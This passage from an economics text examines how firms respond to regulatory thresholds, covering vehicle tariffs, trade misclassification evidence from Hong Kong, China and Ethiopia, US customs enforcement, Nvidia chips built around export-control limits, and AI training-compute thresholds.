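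Gillitzer and colleagues explain such vehicles with a theory that treats each good as a bundle of characteristics, following the economists Gorman and Lancaster. Suppose vehicles have two characteristics, passenger space and stability, and the government charges a higher tax rate on vehicles whose stability is above some line. Buyers who would have chosen slightly more stability than the line allows can give up a little of it and pay the lower rate on the whole vehicle. Their choices bunch at the line and leave a gap just above it.

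In this theory, two goods are different products if they have different ratios of characteristics. Two one-pound packs of flour are the same product as one two-pound pack, but a motorcycle with room for eight combines space and stability in a new ratio. If nobody sold that combination before, the tax line has created a product, as export limits have with some AI chips. The line can also eliminate products by pushing vehicles just above it off the market.

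The new products are inferior in that their buyers would have preferred something else at the same tax rate. But Gillitzer and colleagues prove that when a government can use only two rates, some difference between them is almost always worthwhile.

They also derive a condition for where to put the line. At the best position, the effects of raising it slightly must balance:

gain to buyers already at the line = tax lost from buyers who move down to it − extra tax from buyers already at it

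Suppose vehicles with passenger space above a certain limit pay the higher rate. If the government raises the limit slightly, 1,000 buyers already at the limit each gain $30 from a roomier vehicle, after paying for it, including $10 more in tax because it costs more. But 20 other buyers now choose a vehicle at the limit instead of a larger one, and each pays $2,000 less tax. Buyers gain $30,000, and the government loses $40,000 − $10,000 = $30,000.

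If a dollar is worth the same to buyers and the government, the limit is in the right place. If 40 buyers would move down instead of 20, the government would lose $70,000 and the limit would be too high. So, other things equal, the limit should go where few people would change their purchase to get under it. Gillitzer and colleagues suggest this may be at a particularly unattractive combination of characteristics.

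That advice assumes that buyers have to use the combination of features that the government taxes. Passengers in Indonesia did ride on three wheels, but Ford's customers never had to use the rear seat, so even a very unattractive seat could not discourage them from buying the van.

When a tariff category depends on removable features, a manufacturer only has to pay to have them in place on the day of inspection. A category based on permanent features would have been harder for Ford to meet. The Pathfinder's fixed rear seats and relocated fuel tank, for example, took up cargo space that a delivery business would want.

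### Fixed criteria or purpose

A fixed checklist lets importers work out their duty in advance and lets officers check the goods at the dock. It also leaves less room for corruption. Harberger (1995), in *Tax Lore for Budding Reformers*, doubts that anything is a surer temptation than an inspector's power to choose between categories with very different rates. An inspector could threaten to use the higher category and take a bribe for using the correct one, without costing the treasury anything. Such threats are more believable if the category depends on a manufacturer's intentions.

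Harberger prefers a uniform tariff. If the rate had been the same for cars and trucks, Ford would have had no reason to install the seat.

Manufacturers can look for the cheapest way to satisfy a checklist, as Ford did. Asking about purpose makes that harder, but officers at the border rarely have the evidence it requires. The engineer's email and the removal contract came from Ford's own records. A large scheme that runs for years is likely to leave such evidence, but a single shipment is much less likely to.

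The appeals court considered the purpose of the van but not the purpose of the duty, a 1960s retaliation against European trucks applied here to vans from Turkey. Its approach made the category harder to avoid, but whether the category made sense was a matter for Congress.

Customs could also keep a fixed criterion but check it later. Some American tariff categories depend on actual use, and importers must prove within three years that they used the goods as stated. If the passenger-vehicle category worked this way, Ford would have had to show that the rear seats stayed in and carried people. Officers would not need to know why Ford installed them, and the rule would apply equally to the durable seat and the cheap one.

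This seems better than judging intentions when a feature is easy to remove and officials can trace the product afterwards, as they can trace vehicles by identification number. But it would create more paperwork for honest importers of passenger cars, and an owner could still take the seat out after the last check.

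## Hong Kong's exports to China: detecting goods declared under the wrong code

Ford had to build and install a rear seat to get the lower tariff. An importer can misclassify a good, or declare it under a code that does not describe it, without a redesigned part or removal contract that a court could later examine. Economists have found signs of misclassification by comparing two governments' records of the same trade.

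### Codes without an order

Customs services around the world share a system of six-digit product codes, and each country can add digits of its own. The first four digits identify a group of similar products. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, give the example of group 8459, which includes machine tools for drilling, boring and milling. China's 1998 tariffs in this group depended mainly on whether a machine was numerically controlled, meaning that it followed programmed instructions:

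| Code | Product | Tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 845921 | Drilling machines, numerically controlled | 26.7% |
| 845929 | Other drilling machines | 35% |
| 845931 | Boring-milling machines, numerically controlled | 26.7% |
| 845939 | Other boring-milling machines | 37% |

These numbers only label types of goods, so no machine is slightly above or below 845929, and the codes on both sides of it have a lower tariff. A researcher could count the shipments under each code, but a large number under 845921 might only mean that Chinese factories wanted programmable drills. In Pakistan, researchers could use the number of people with incomes further from a notch to estimate roughly how many to expect near it, but the number of boring machines is little help in estimating how many drills to expect.

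Customs services also rely heavily on what importers tell them. In the United States, the importer or a broker declares the code, country of origin and value of the goods. If customs does not finalise the duty within a year, the rate the importer claimed becomes final. The Trade Fraud Task Force's *A Resource Guide to Trade Fraud Enforcement* (2026) describes these rules and puts the number of active importers at more than 450,000.

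### Two records of one shipment

When goods go from Hong Kong to mainland China, the exporter reports them to Hong Kong customs and the importer reports them to Chinese customs. Only the importer owes Chinese tax, so the exporter has less reason to lie. The evasion gap is the exporting side's recorded trade in a product minus the importing side's record of the same trade. Fisman and Wei measure it in natural logarithms:

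gap = log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China)

The gap is zero when the records match and positive when goods are missing from the Chinese record.

Suppose Hong Kong records 100,000 wooden chairs and 100,000 metal chairs leaving for China, each worth $100. China taxes wooden chairs at 40 per cent and metal ones at 20 per cent. Importers declare 30,000 of the wooden chairs as metal, which saves them $600,000 in tax. Chinese records show $7 million of wooden chairs and $13 million of metal ones. The gap is log(10/7) = 0.36 for wooden chairs and log(10/13) = −0.26 for metal ones.

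The importers could also have cheated by declaring every wooden chair at $70, or by leaving 30,000 wooden chairs off the forms altogether. All three methods produce the same gap in the value of wooden chairs, but the other gaps differ:

| What importers do | Value gap, wooden | Value gap, metal | Quantity gap, wooden | Quantity gap, metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare 30,000 wooden chairs as metal | 0.36 | −0.26 | 0.36 | −0.26 |
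| Declare wooden chairs at $70 each | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not declare 30,000 wooden chairs | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

Only misclassification produces too many metal chairs in the Chinese records.

The comparison also distinguishes relabelling from real responses, which a histogram cannot do. If Chinese buyers switch to metal chairs because the tax on them is lower, both governments record more metal chairs and the gap between their records does not change. If a manufacturer redesigns a product to fit a lower-tax category, as Ford said it had done with its van, both governments can truthfully record the new category.

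### Higher taxes and missing imports

Fisman and Wei applied this method to 1,663 products that Hong Kong exported to China in 1998. They chose that year because China kept a single tariff schedule throughout it. Their tax rate is the tariff plus value-added tax, which ranged from 13 to 104 per cent and averaged 36 per cent. They estimated

gap = α + β × tax rate

where α is a constant and β shows how the gap changes with the tax. Their estimate of β was 2.93, with a standard error of 0.74. An extra percentage point of tax therefore went with a gap about 3 per cent larger. If Chinese records matched Hong Kong's exactly for a product with a 36 per cent tax, the estimate predicts that at 46 per cent they would show only about $75 of every $100 exported.

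Fisman and Wei concluded that China's average tax rate was already so high that raising it would reduce revenue. If recorded imports fall by β per cent for each extra percentage point of tax, revenue peaks at a rate of 1/β, which is about 34 per cent using the estimated β. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for β runs from about 1.5 to 4.4, so the peak could be anywhere from 23 to 68 per cent. The evidence that evasion increased with the tax rate is much stronger than the evidence about revenue.

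Most of the effect came from high tax rates. Below 34 per cent, Fisman and Wei found no clear relationship between the tax and the gap. Between 34 and 42 per cent, each extra percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 6 per cent larger. Above 42 per cent, the figure was about 3 per cent. Fisman and Wei suggest that evasion may have a fixed cost, so that it is worthwhile only when the tax is high enough. Carmakers seem to have faced a similar choice when deciding which models to adjust for the Gas Guzzler Tax. In China, part of the fixed cost was the risk of severe and unpredictable punishment, since the government had executed some importers and customs officials for tariff evasion.

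### The tax on similar products

The relationship between tax and the gap does not show how importers cheated, because all three methods become more rewarding as the tax rises. Fisman and Wei therefore added the average tax on the other products in the same four-digit group:

gap = α + β₁ × tax on this product + β₂ × tax on similar products

An importer who smuggles wooden chairs or understates their value saves the same amount of tax whatever the rate on metal chairs. The rate on metal chairs matters only to an importer who might declare the wooden chairs as metal. If misclassification is common, β₂ should therefore be negative, because a lower tax on similar products makes the false code more attractive.

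The estimates were 6.07 for β₁ and −3.16 for β₂. Suppose two products are both taxed at 40 per cent, but products similar to the first are taxed at 40 per cent and products similar to the second at 30 per cent. The ratio of Hong Kong's recorded exports to China's recorded imports would be about 37 per cent higher for the second product.

The estimated effect of a product's own tax doubled in this regression because products with high taxes usually belong to groups with high taxes. Importers of those goods have a lot to gain from evasion but little from declaring them under a similar product's code. The simpler regression combined these two effects.

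The evidence from quantities is clearer. When the regression left out the tax on similar products, a product's own tax had no statistically significant effect on the quantity gap. When the regression included it, β₁ was 8.37 and β₂ was −7.93. These nearly cancel, so if China had raised the tax on every product in a group by one point, the quantity gap would hardly have changed. One would expect this if importers declared the goods but put some of them under codes with lower taxes.

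For the same 981 products, the estimates in the value regression were 8.32 and −4.65, so raising every tax in a group by one point would increase the value gap by about 3.7 per cent. Value was disappearing without a matching loss of quantity, which suggests that importers also understated prices. Fisman and Wei call the evidence for this "limited" in their introduction but describe the practice as widespread in their conclusion. "Limited" seems right, because this evidence depends on comparing two imprecise regressions, whereas the estimate for the tax on similar products is a direct test of misclassification.

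In 1996, the highest and lowest taxes within a four-digit furniture group differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the evasion gap was 64 per cent higher for the products with the highest tax. China introduced uniform furniture taxes in 1997, which removed the reason to misclassify, and the difference in the evasion gap fell to about 3 per cent.

Taxes fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points across all products between 1997 and 1998. The gap shrank more where the tax fell more. The effect of similar products' taxes was again negative, but significant only at the 10 per cent level. The 1997 rates are approximate because China changed its tariffs on 1 October, so Fisman and Wei averaged the old and new rates, giving the old ones three-quarters of the weight. Some importers may have delayed shipments until the lower rates applied.

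### Other explanations for the gap

Random recording errors would make the gap noisy, but they would not make it rise with the tax rate. The gap was very noisy, since the tax rate explained only 2 per cent of its variation. The average gap was also slightly negative, which means that for a typical product China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports. The size of a gap is therefore a poor measure of how much tax importers evaded, and the useful evidence is how the gap changes with the tax rate.

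Goods that only passed through Hong Kong are a more serious problem. They were worth more than five times as much as the territory's own exports to China. Taiwan did not allow direct trade with the mainland, so its exporters often gave Hong Kong as the destination. China was supposed to record such goods under their original source but recorded some as imports from Hong Kong. Fisman and Wei argue that these mistakes should not depend on the tax, because the same rate applied whichever source was recorded.

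They also repeated the analysis using only products for which Hong Kong's own exports made up a larger share of the total. The main analysis required at least 1 per cent. The results hold up less evenly than their summary suggests:

| Minimum share of Hong Kong's own exports | Effect of own tax on value gap | Effect of similar products' tax on value gap | Effect of similar products' tax on quantity gap |
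|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.82 | −3.57 | −7.40 |
| 5% | 3.10 | −2.16 | −9.14 |
| 10% | 4.03 | −1.31 | −7.17 |

(The estimates in the second column come from regressions without similar products' taxes.) In the value regressions, the effect of similar products' taxes shrinks as the sample gets cleaner and is no longer statistically significant, even at the 10 per cent level. In the quantity regressions, it remains large and significant. The case for misclassification therefore depends mainly on the quantity regressions.

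Exempt imports are something like a placebo group, since an importer who owes no tariff has less to gain from a false code. On average, about 80 per cent of a product's imports were exempt. When the tax rate was one percentage point higher, the gap was about 17 per cent larger for a product with no exemptions and about 1 per cent larger for a fully exempt one. In the value regression, this difference is less than twice its standard error, although Fisman and Wei call it highly significant. The 17 per cent figure is also an extrapolation, because few products had no exemptions.

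Export records usually leave out freight and insurance, while import records include them. If these costs add the same percentage to every product, they lower all the gaps equally and do not affect β. The costs could create a false relationship between taxes and gaps if products with high taxes were unusually cheap to transport. Fisman and Wei did not measure transport costs, but a later study in Ethiopia did.

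Honest disagreement is the hardest explanation to exclude. Two customs services can examine the same machine and choose different codes. Disagreements unrelated to tax only add noise. But an importer who sees two defensible codes has a reason to choose the one with the lower tax, while the exporter has no such reason. That would produce the same pattern as fraud. The records show that importers' choice of codes depended on tax, but not how many of those choices were fraudulent.

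The comparison also misses fraud when the exporter files the same false code as the importer, because the records then match. The test doesn't detect switches between four-digit groups either. For example, US investigators have caught importers declaring honey as sugar syrup, which is in a different chapter of the tariff.

### Missing imports in Ethiopia

Mengistu, Molla and Mascagni (2019), in *Tax Evasion and Missing Imports*, studied Ethiopian imports from ten rich countries between 2005 and 2015. They followed the same products from the same countries over time, so lasting differences between products could not produce the result. Some of the tax changes came from a 10 per cent surtax that Ethiopia introduced on many goods in 2007.

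The tax rates written in Ethiopian law had no clear relationship with the evasion gap. Mengistu and colleagues then used the rates importers actually paid after exemptions, which averaged 29 per cent in 2015, compared with 46 per cent in law. Each extra percentage point in the rate paid was associated with a gap about 1.1 per cent larger.

That is good evidence that exemptions matter, but the rates paid and much of the import data come from Ethiopian customs records. If more exempt shipments appeared in those records in some years, the average tax and the gap could both fall without any change in evasion. This objection applies less to the 2007 surtax, because the government imposed it. Comparing 2006 with 2008 gave a similar estimate of 1.2 per cent, although this comparison also used the rates that importers paid.

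The Ethiopian customs records also list freight and insurance for each shipment, which allows a direct test of how transport costs affect the estimate. These costs averaged about 10 per cent of the value of imports in 2015 and were lower for products with higher taxes. Removing them raised the estimate only from 1.144 to 1.158.

Ethiopian importers seem to have cheated differently from those in China. Almost all of the effect came from missing quantities rather than low prices. Ethiopian customs kept a database of expected prices and often ignored the price on the invoice, so there was little point in understating it. The effect of similar products' taxes was very small, and no longer significant once Mengistu and colleagues allowed for changes common to all products in a given year. This may be because many Ethiopian exemptions depended on who was importing as well as on the product's code.

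The Ethiopian data therefore support the finding that the gap rises with tax, but not the finding that misclassification causes much of it. Estimates for other countries vary widely. Mengistu and colleagues cite studies that found an effect in Tanzania similar to China's, 1.4 per cent in Mozambique, 0.1 per cent in India and almost none in Kenya. Studies that follow the same products over time generally find smaller effects.

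### American enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The higher US tariffs on Chinese goods have affected some kinds of fraud more than others. A tariff that adds the same rate to all Chinese products increases the reward for understating their value or claiming that they came from elsewhere. But it gives importers no new reason to declare one Chinese product under another's code, because the difference between the two products' rates stays the same. Antidumping duties do create such a reason, because they apply to particular products that the government considers unfairly cheap. The Trade Fraud Task Force says these duties sometimes exceed 600 per cent of a product's declared value.

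The US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security set up this task force in August 2025, and in July 2026 they announced that its total had passed $1 billion. The IRS's *Trade Fraud Task Force surpasses $1 billion in recoveries and charged losses* (2026) describes this total as recoveries, penalties, forfeitures and losses alleged in criminal charges. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump task force uncovers more than $1B in alleged trade fraud* (2026) reports that only $150 million related to pending cases. The task force uses the total to measure its own success, so it has an obvious interest in a large figure. The total covers false origins and unsafe products as well as false codes, and it is not an estimate of how much duty importers evade.

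One settlement, with Perfectus Aluminum and related companies, was worth $549.5 million. The companies had imported more than 2.2 million aluminium "pallets" as finished goods, which were not subject to the antidumping duties on aluminium extrusions (long pieces made by forcing metal through a shaped opening). Investigators found that the pallets were just extrusions spot-welded together, and that the companies never sold any. The welding, like Ford's rear seat, changed the goods physically but was of no use to customers.

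Several smaller cases also concerned how importers described their goods. The Trade Fraud Task Force lists a $12.4 million settlement over quartz countertops and a $4.9 million settlement with a patio furniture company over aluminium parts. In the Wanxiang case, the importer allegedly used false codes to avoid duties of more than 92 per cent on roller bearings. The government's claims in the settlements remained allegations unless the company admitted them.

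Insiders and competitors uncover some of these schemes. The Perfectus settlement began with lawsuits by people who worked for American competitors, according to Sidley's *DOJ Rule Filing Helps Make White Collar Fraud Enforcement Restructuring Final*. US law lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. *DOJ Announces the Largest Customs Fraud Settlement in False Claims Act History* reports that the whistleblower in a separate $54.4 million case, over tungsten carbide from China, received $9.75 million. Such rewards produce evidence that trade statistics lack, but they are more likely to produce cases where the duties are large and rivals are well informed.

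Customs officials also review shipping records for anomalies, and the National Law Review reports that the task force will use analytics to look for signs of misclassification, undervaluation and false origins. An importer who switches to a code with a lower tariff just after the tariff on the old one rises would be an obvious target. But the importer may have started buying a different product, so officials would still need to inspect the goods or the company's records.

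A fall in the declared value of Chinese shipments could reflect real price cuts or false invoices, so it would be as ambiguous as the bunching of parcels just below $800. But a real price cut should appear in both Chinese and American records, while a false invoice given to American customs should create a gap between them.

US customs may soon be able to make that comparison for individual shipments. An executive order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) told the Homeland Security secretary to take steps within 90 days towards requiring the documents that foreign exporters must file with their own customs services. By mid-October the government was implementing the order in stages and still considering broader disclosures about supply chains, according to the customs broker Shapiro's guide, *Executive Order 14411 and Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026).

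Matching individual shipments would be far more precise than comparing annual totals, but it could make the export records less reliable. Hong Kong's records were useful to economists partly because exporters had little reason to falsify them. If American officials check every import against the exporter's filing, a dishonest importer will want the exporter to file the same false code, just as a held-out test stops being a fair check once an AI system can train on it.

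## AI chips and training compute: thresholds in export controls and AI law

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. By November Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, was offering Chinese customers a new chip that fell outside the restrictions. The government changed its criteria a year later, Nvidia redesigned its chips again, and both have kept adjusting since. These changes are easier to follow than most of the tariff cases because chipmakers publish the figures the rules depend on.

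The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, requires an export licence for chips that meet its criteria, and for several years its policy was to refuse most applications for China. Each limit was therefore a notch, because exporters could freely ship a chip slightly below it to China but usually could not ship one slightly above it.

### Bandwidth between chips

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and its processing performance reached at least 4,800 on a scale explained below. Connection speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, which constantly pass results to one another.

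Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 for processing and had a bandwidth of exactly 600. Its successor, the H100, scored about 15,800 and had a bandwidth of 900. Since the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with bandwidth cut to 400. Both kept the original's processing performance for AI work.

Neither chip was very close to the limit of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia builds the connection from links of 50 gigabytes a second each, so 550 should have been low enough. A researcher looking for bunching in the last few per cent below 600 would have missed both chips.

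CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes these designs as legal. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The rule replaced the bandwidth condition with measures that Nvidia's bandwidth cut had not affected.

### Processing performance and density

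The main criterion since 2023 has been total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates the TPP of Nvidia's H200, which performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, as 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Chips can usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by length in bits makes the results for different lengths comparable. If the results still differ, the highest one is the chip's TPP.

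The other new measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The bureau added it "to prevent technical workarounds", in particular to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into something as powerful as a few restricted ones. CSET suggests officials wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600, but this alone would have covered old data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Newer chips do more work in the same area, so density helps separate them from old ones.

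For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 rule created two levels of control:

| Requirement for export to China | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Full licence, usually refused | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to the bureau, which can object | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

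Other chips, such as those for gaming, need advance notice if their TPP is 4,800 or more and nothing if it is lower. Deciding what a chip was "designed or marketed" for raises some of the same questions about purpose as Ford's van did. CSET expects officials to look at the chip's features and its advertising.

The rule also adds up the performance of all the chips on one circuit board, so a manufacturer can't stay below the limit by mounting several small chips together. The Jerusalem families reportedly did something similar when they joined two small flats.

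### Chips made for the new limits

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, has a TPP of about 5,285, so the 2023 rule covered it. At the end of that year Nvidia released the RTX 4090D for China, with 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384. At the same clock speed, its TPP is

5,285 × 14,592 / 16,384 = 4,707

which is 2 per cent below the limit. The memory stayed the same.

The H20, a data-centre chip for China, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the levels that would have required advance notice (a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2). Two smaller chips that Nvidia designed at about the same time were also near a threshold. The L20 has a density of about 3.14, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the minimum of 1,600.

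| Chip for China | Original | What Nvidia reduced | What Nvidia kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Chip-to-chip bandwidth, by a third | Processing performance |
| H800 | H100 | Chip-to-chip bandwidth, by more than half | Processing performance for AI |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | Processing cores, by 11% | Memory and its bandwidth |
| H20 | H100 | TPP, by 85% | Chip-to-chip bandwidth of 900 GB/s |

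With the H20, Nvidia reversed the choice it had made a year earlier. The export controls no longer counted bandwidth between chips, so Nvidia restored it to the full 900 gigabytes per second and cut processing instead. The H20 also has more memory than the standard H100 and can read it faster.

The H20's low density depends on the size of its silicon. Nvidia made it from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of the processing switched off. A chip half that size with the same TPP would have had a density of 5.8, and the rule would have covered it. This is a little like Japan's fuel-economy rules, under which a manufacturer could qualify for an easier standard by making a car heavier.

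Fast memory matters most when people use a finished model. To produce each fragment of text, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. If the parameters take up 40 gigabytes and the chip serves one user at a time, an H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, can produce at most 100 fragments a second. An H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, can produce at most about 84. Training depends much more on processing speed, and the H20 is far weaker than the H100 in that respect.

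### A limit drawn around chips already on sale

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all. The requirement also covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip bandwidth, the attributes that Nvidia had kept. The government softened its position that summer, and in January 2026 it relaxed the policy for much more powerful chips.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below both limits. Applications for chips above either limit still face a presumption of denial.

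A product near a threshold is evidence that its maker responded to the threshold only if the threshold came first. By Introl's calculation, the MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, within 1 per cent of the new limit. AMD launched it in 2024, before this limit existed, so the more likely explanation is that officials chose a number just above it, although in a histogram it would look like another chip designed to stay under the limit. Officials may have based the 2022 limit on an existing chip too, since the A100's bandwidth is exactly 600.

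The January rule also leaves little reason to design a new chip to fit its limits. It covers only models that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Exporters must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. A model's exports to China can have at most half the total processing performance that American customers have received. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

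### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them from a data centre in a third country. The bureau had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). CSET had identified this gap when the 2023 rule came out.

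A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already providing such computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

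"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them are below this threshold and 758 are above it. The rule thus creates a new quantity notch, and the obvious way to stay below it is to split the chips across data centers. To prevent that, the rule adds up the TPP of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole.

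The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule would treat the sites as one, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. Some operators may run their sites independently, while others may only rearrange contracts and network connections so that the sites no longer count as linked.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for online shoppers. This exemption creates a characteristic notch, because the legal treatment of the same chips depends on what the customer runs on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud providers as regulators' intermediaries, had already warned about this kind of test, because customers might disguise a computing job with changes smaller than the ordinary variation between algorithms. It said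 that anyone designing a classification scheme therefore needs to plan for such tricks beforehand.

### Few products and clear intent

Whether this counts as bunching depends on what the term is meant to show, but there are far too few chips for a density test. CSET examined more than 100 for its analysis of the 2023 rule, compared with Pakistan's four million tax returns, and few of them were near a limit. Many also share a design, so they are not independent observations.

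The chips' history is better evidence. Nvidia sold the unmodified versions elsewhere, and these show what it would have made without the rule, so there is no need to estimate that from a fitted curve. The A800 appeared just after the 2022 limits and the H20 after those of 2023, and each differs from its original mainly in the attribute that the rule measured at the time. Nvidia also said publicly in 2022 that the A800 met the government's test for export and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

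It is harder to say whether Nvidia evaded the rules. The controls were meant to limit China's ability to train advanced AI models, but the bureau itself judged that chips below the 2022 limits could still do much of that work. On this reading, Nvidia complied with the limits but defeated their purpose. The bureau was justifying a stricter rule, so it had an interest in making that judgment, but the specifications support it, since Nvidia did not reduce the AI processing performance of the A800 and H800.

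The other reading is that a published limit defines what companies may sell. The bureau writes that it tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade", which implies that it wanted some trade to continue. A government that allows everything below 600 should expect products at 400. Nvidia also made no false declaration, and customs officers could check the products.

Each reading fits some of the chips. The A800 and H800 most clearly defeated the purpose of a limit, although they were lawful. The H20 lost 85 per cent of its processing performance, so for training it complied with the 2023 rule in substance. It looks like evasion only if the rule was also meant to limit how well China could run models, and much more of its text is about training. The RTX 4090D lost so little performance that the limit can hardly have changed what buyers could do with it, but gaming chips were never the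 main target.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Some laws apply thresholds to AI models themselves. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists the resulting duties, including notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model, reporting incidents and protecting the model against theft and attack. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which adds a second quantity notch.

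Nobody counts the operations one by one. For the most common type of language model, a standard approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of text used in training. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would use 1.02 × 10²⁵ and be over it.

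Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method and allow an error of up to 30 per cent. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith.

### Fine-tuning, reuse and longer answers

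The total also depends on where training begins and ends. Suppose a company takes a free model that required 8 × 10²⁴ operations and fine-tunes it or trains it further with another 3 × 10²⁴. The company's own training is well below the EU threshold, but the combined total is above it. California counts the original training together with later fine-tuning and other major changes. The AI Act's preamble says the total includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data.

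The Commission's guidelines also make a company that modifies a model legally responsible for it as a provider, normally when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. In the example, that threshold is about 2.7 × 10²⁴. The company is over it but could get below it by training for slightly less time.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes techniques that are likely to cause problems for compute thresholds because they produce a more capable model with the same or less training compute. They include fine-tuning, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a small model instead of training a big one from scratch, and spending more compute when the model answers questions. The last is especially difficult for a training threshold to cover, because the extra operations can let the model solve harder problems but happen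 after training, so they do not count towards the total.

Using less compute is not gaming in itself, since every developer wants to save money. A company that could train the same model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁵ would probably do so even without a law. A cluster of models below the threshold would be suspicious only if similar clusters did not appear elsewhere on the scale.

### Looking for models just below the line

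No one appears to have published a test of whether models cluster below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. A convincing test would be very difficult at present because many developers no longer publish the size of their models or the amount of training data, so outsiders have to estimate the compute. They might know, for example, that a company ran 5,000 H100s for 53 days, but not how efficiently. The total would be 9 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips achieved 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 6.8 × 10²⁴ at 30 per cent, and 1.1 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent. Errors of that size would spread a sharp cluster below the threshold across both sides of it.

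There are also too few models to detect bunching reliably. If 100 of them were spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, only about two would fall in the last 10 per cent below 10²⁵, and finding four there could easily occur by chance. Developers' reports to regulators would be more accurate than outside estimates, but a company that stays below the threshold may not have to report.

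One reason there may be little bunching is that a new generation of models generally needs about ten times the compute of the last, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. If the threshold is slightly above today's largest models, a developer can't build the next generation and stay under it by trimming a few per cent of the compute. Splitting the training between cloud companies, so that none of them sees the full amount, would take more than ten companies.

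That reasoning works for a threshold set just above the largest existing models, but models keep growing while the threshold stays fixed. In 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* judged that the EU threshold of 10²⁵ probably already covered several models, while the 10²⁶ threshold then used in the United States probably covered none. Leading developers now cannot realistically stay below 10²⁵. A smaller developer planning a model of about that size could do so by trimming the training run slightly, which might spare it the additional duties. If anyone is gaming the EU threshold, it is probably developers of this kind.

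### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of these thresholds accept that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that it is still the best available starting point, because more compute tends to produce more capable models and outsiders can partly verify the amount. Developers also know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Tests of what a model can do are closer to what the law is meant to control, but they can't be run until the model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* likewise argues that laws use compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

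On this view, crossing the threshold should lead to a closer look, and the results should determine what the developer has to do. The developer of a harmless model above the line would then have to complete some paperwork and testing. Leaving a dangerous model below the line unexamined is the more serious error, and gaming would produce this error.

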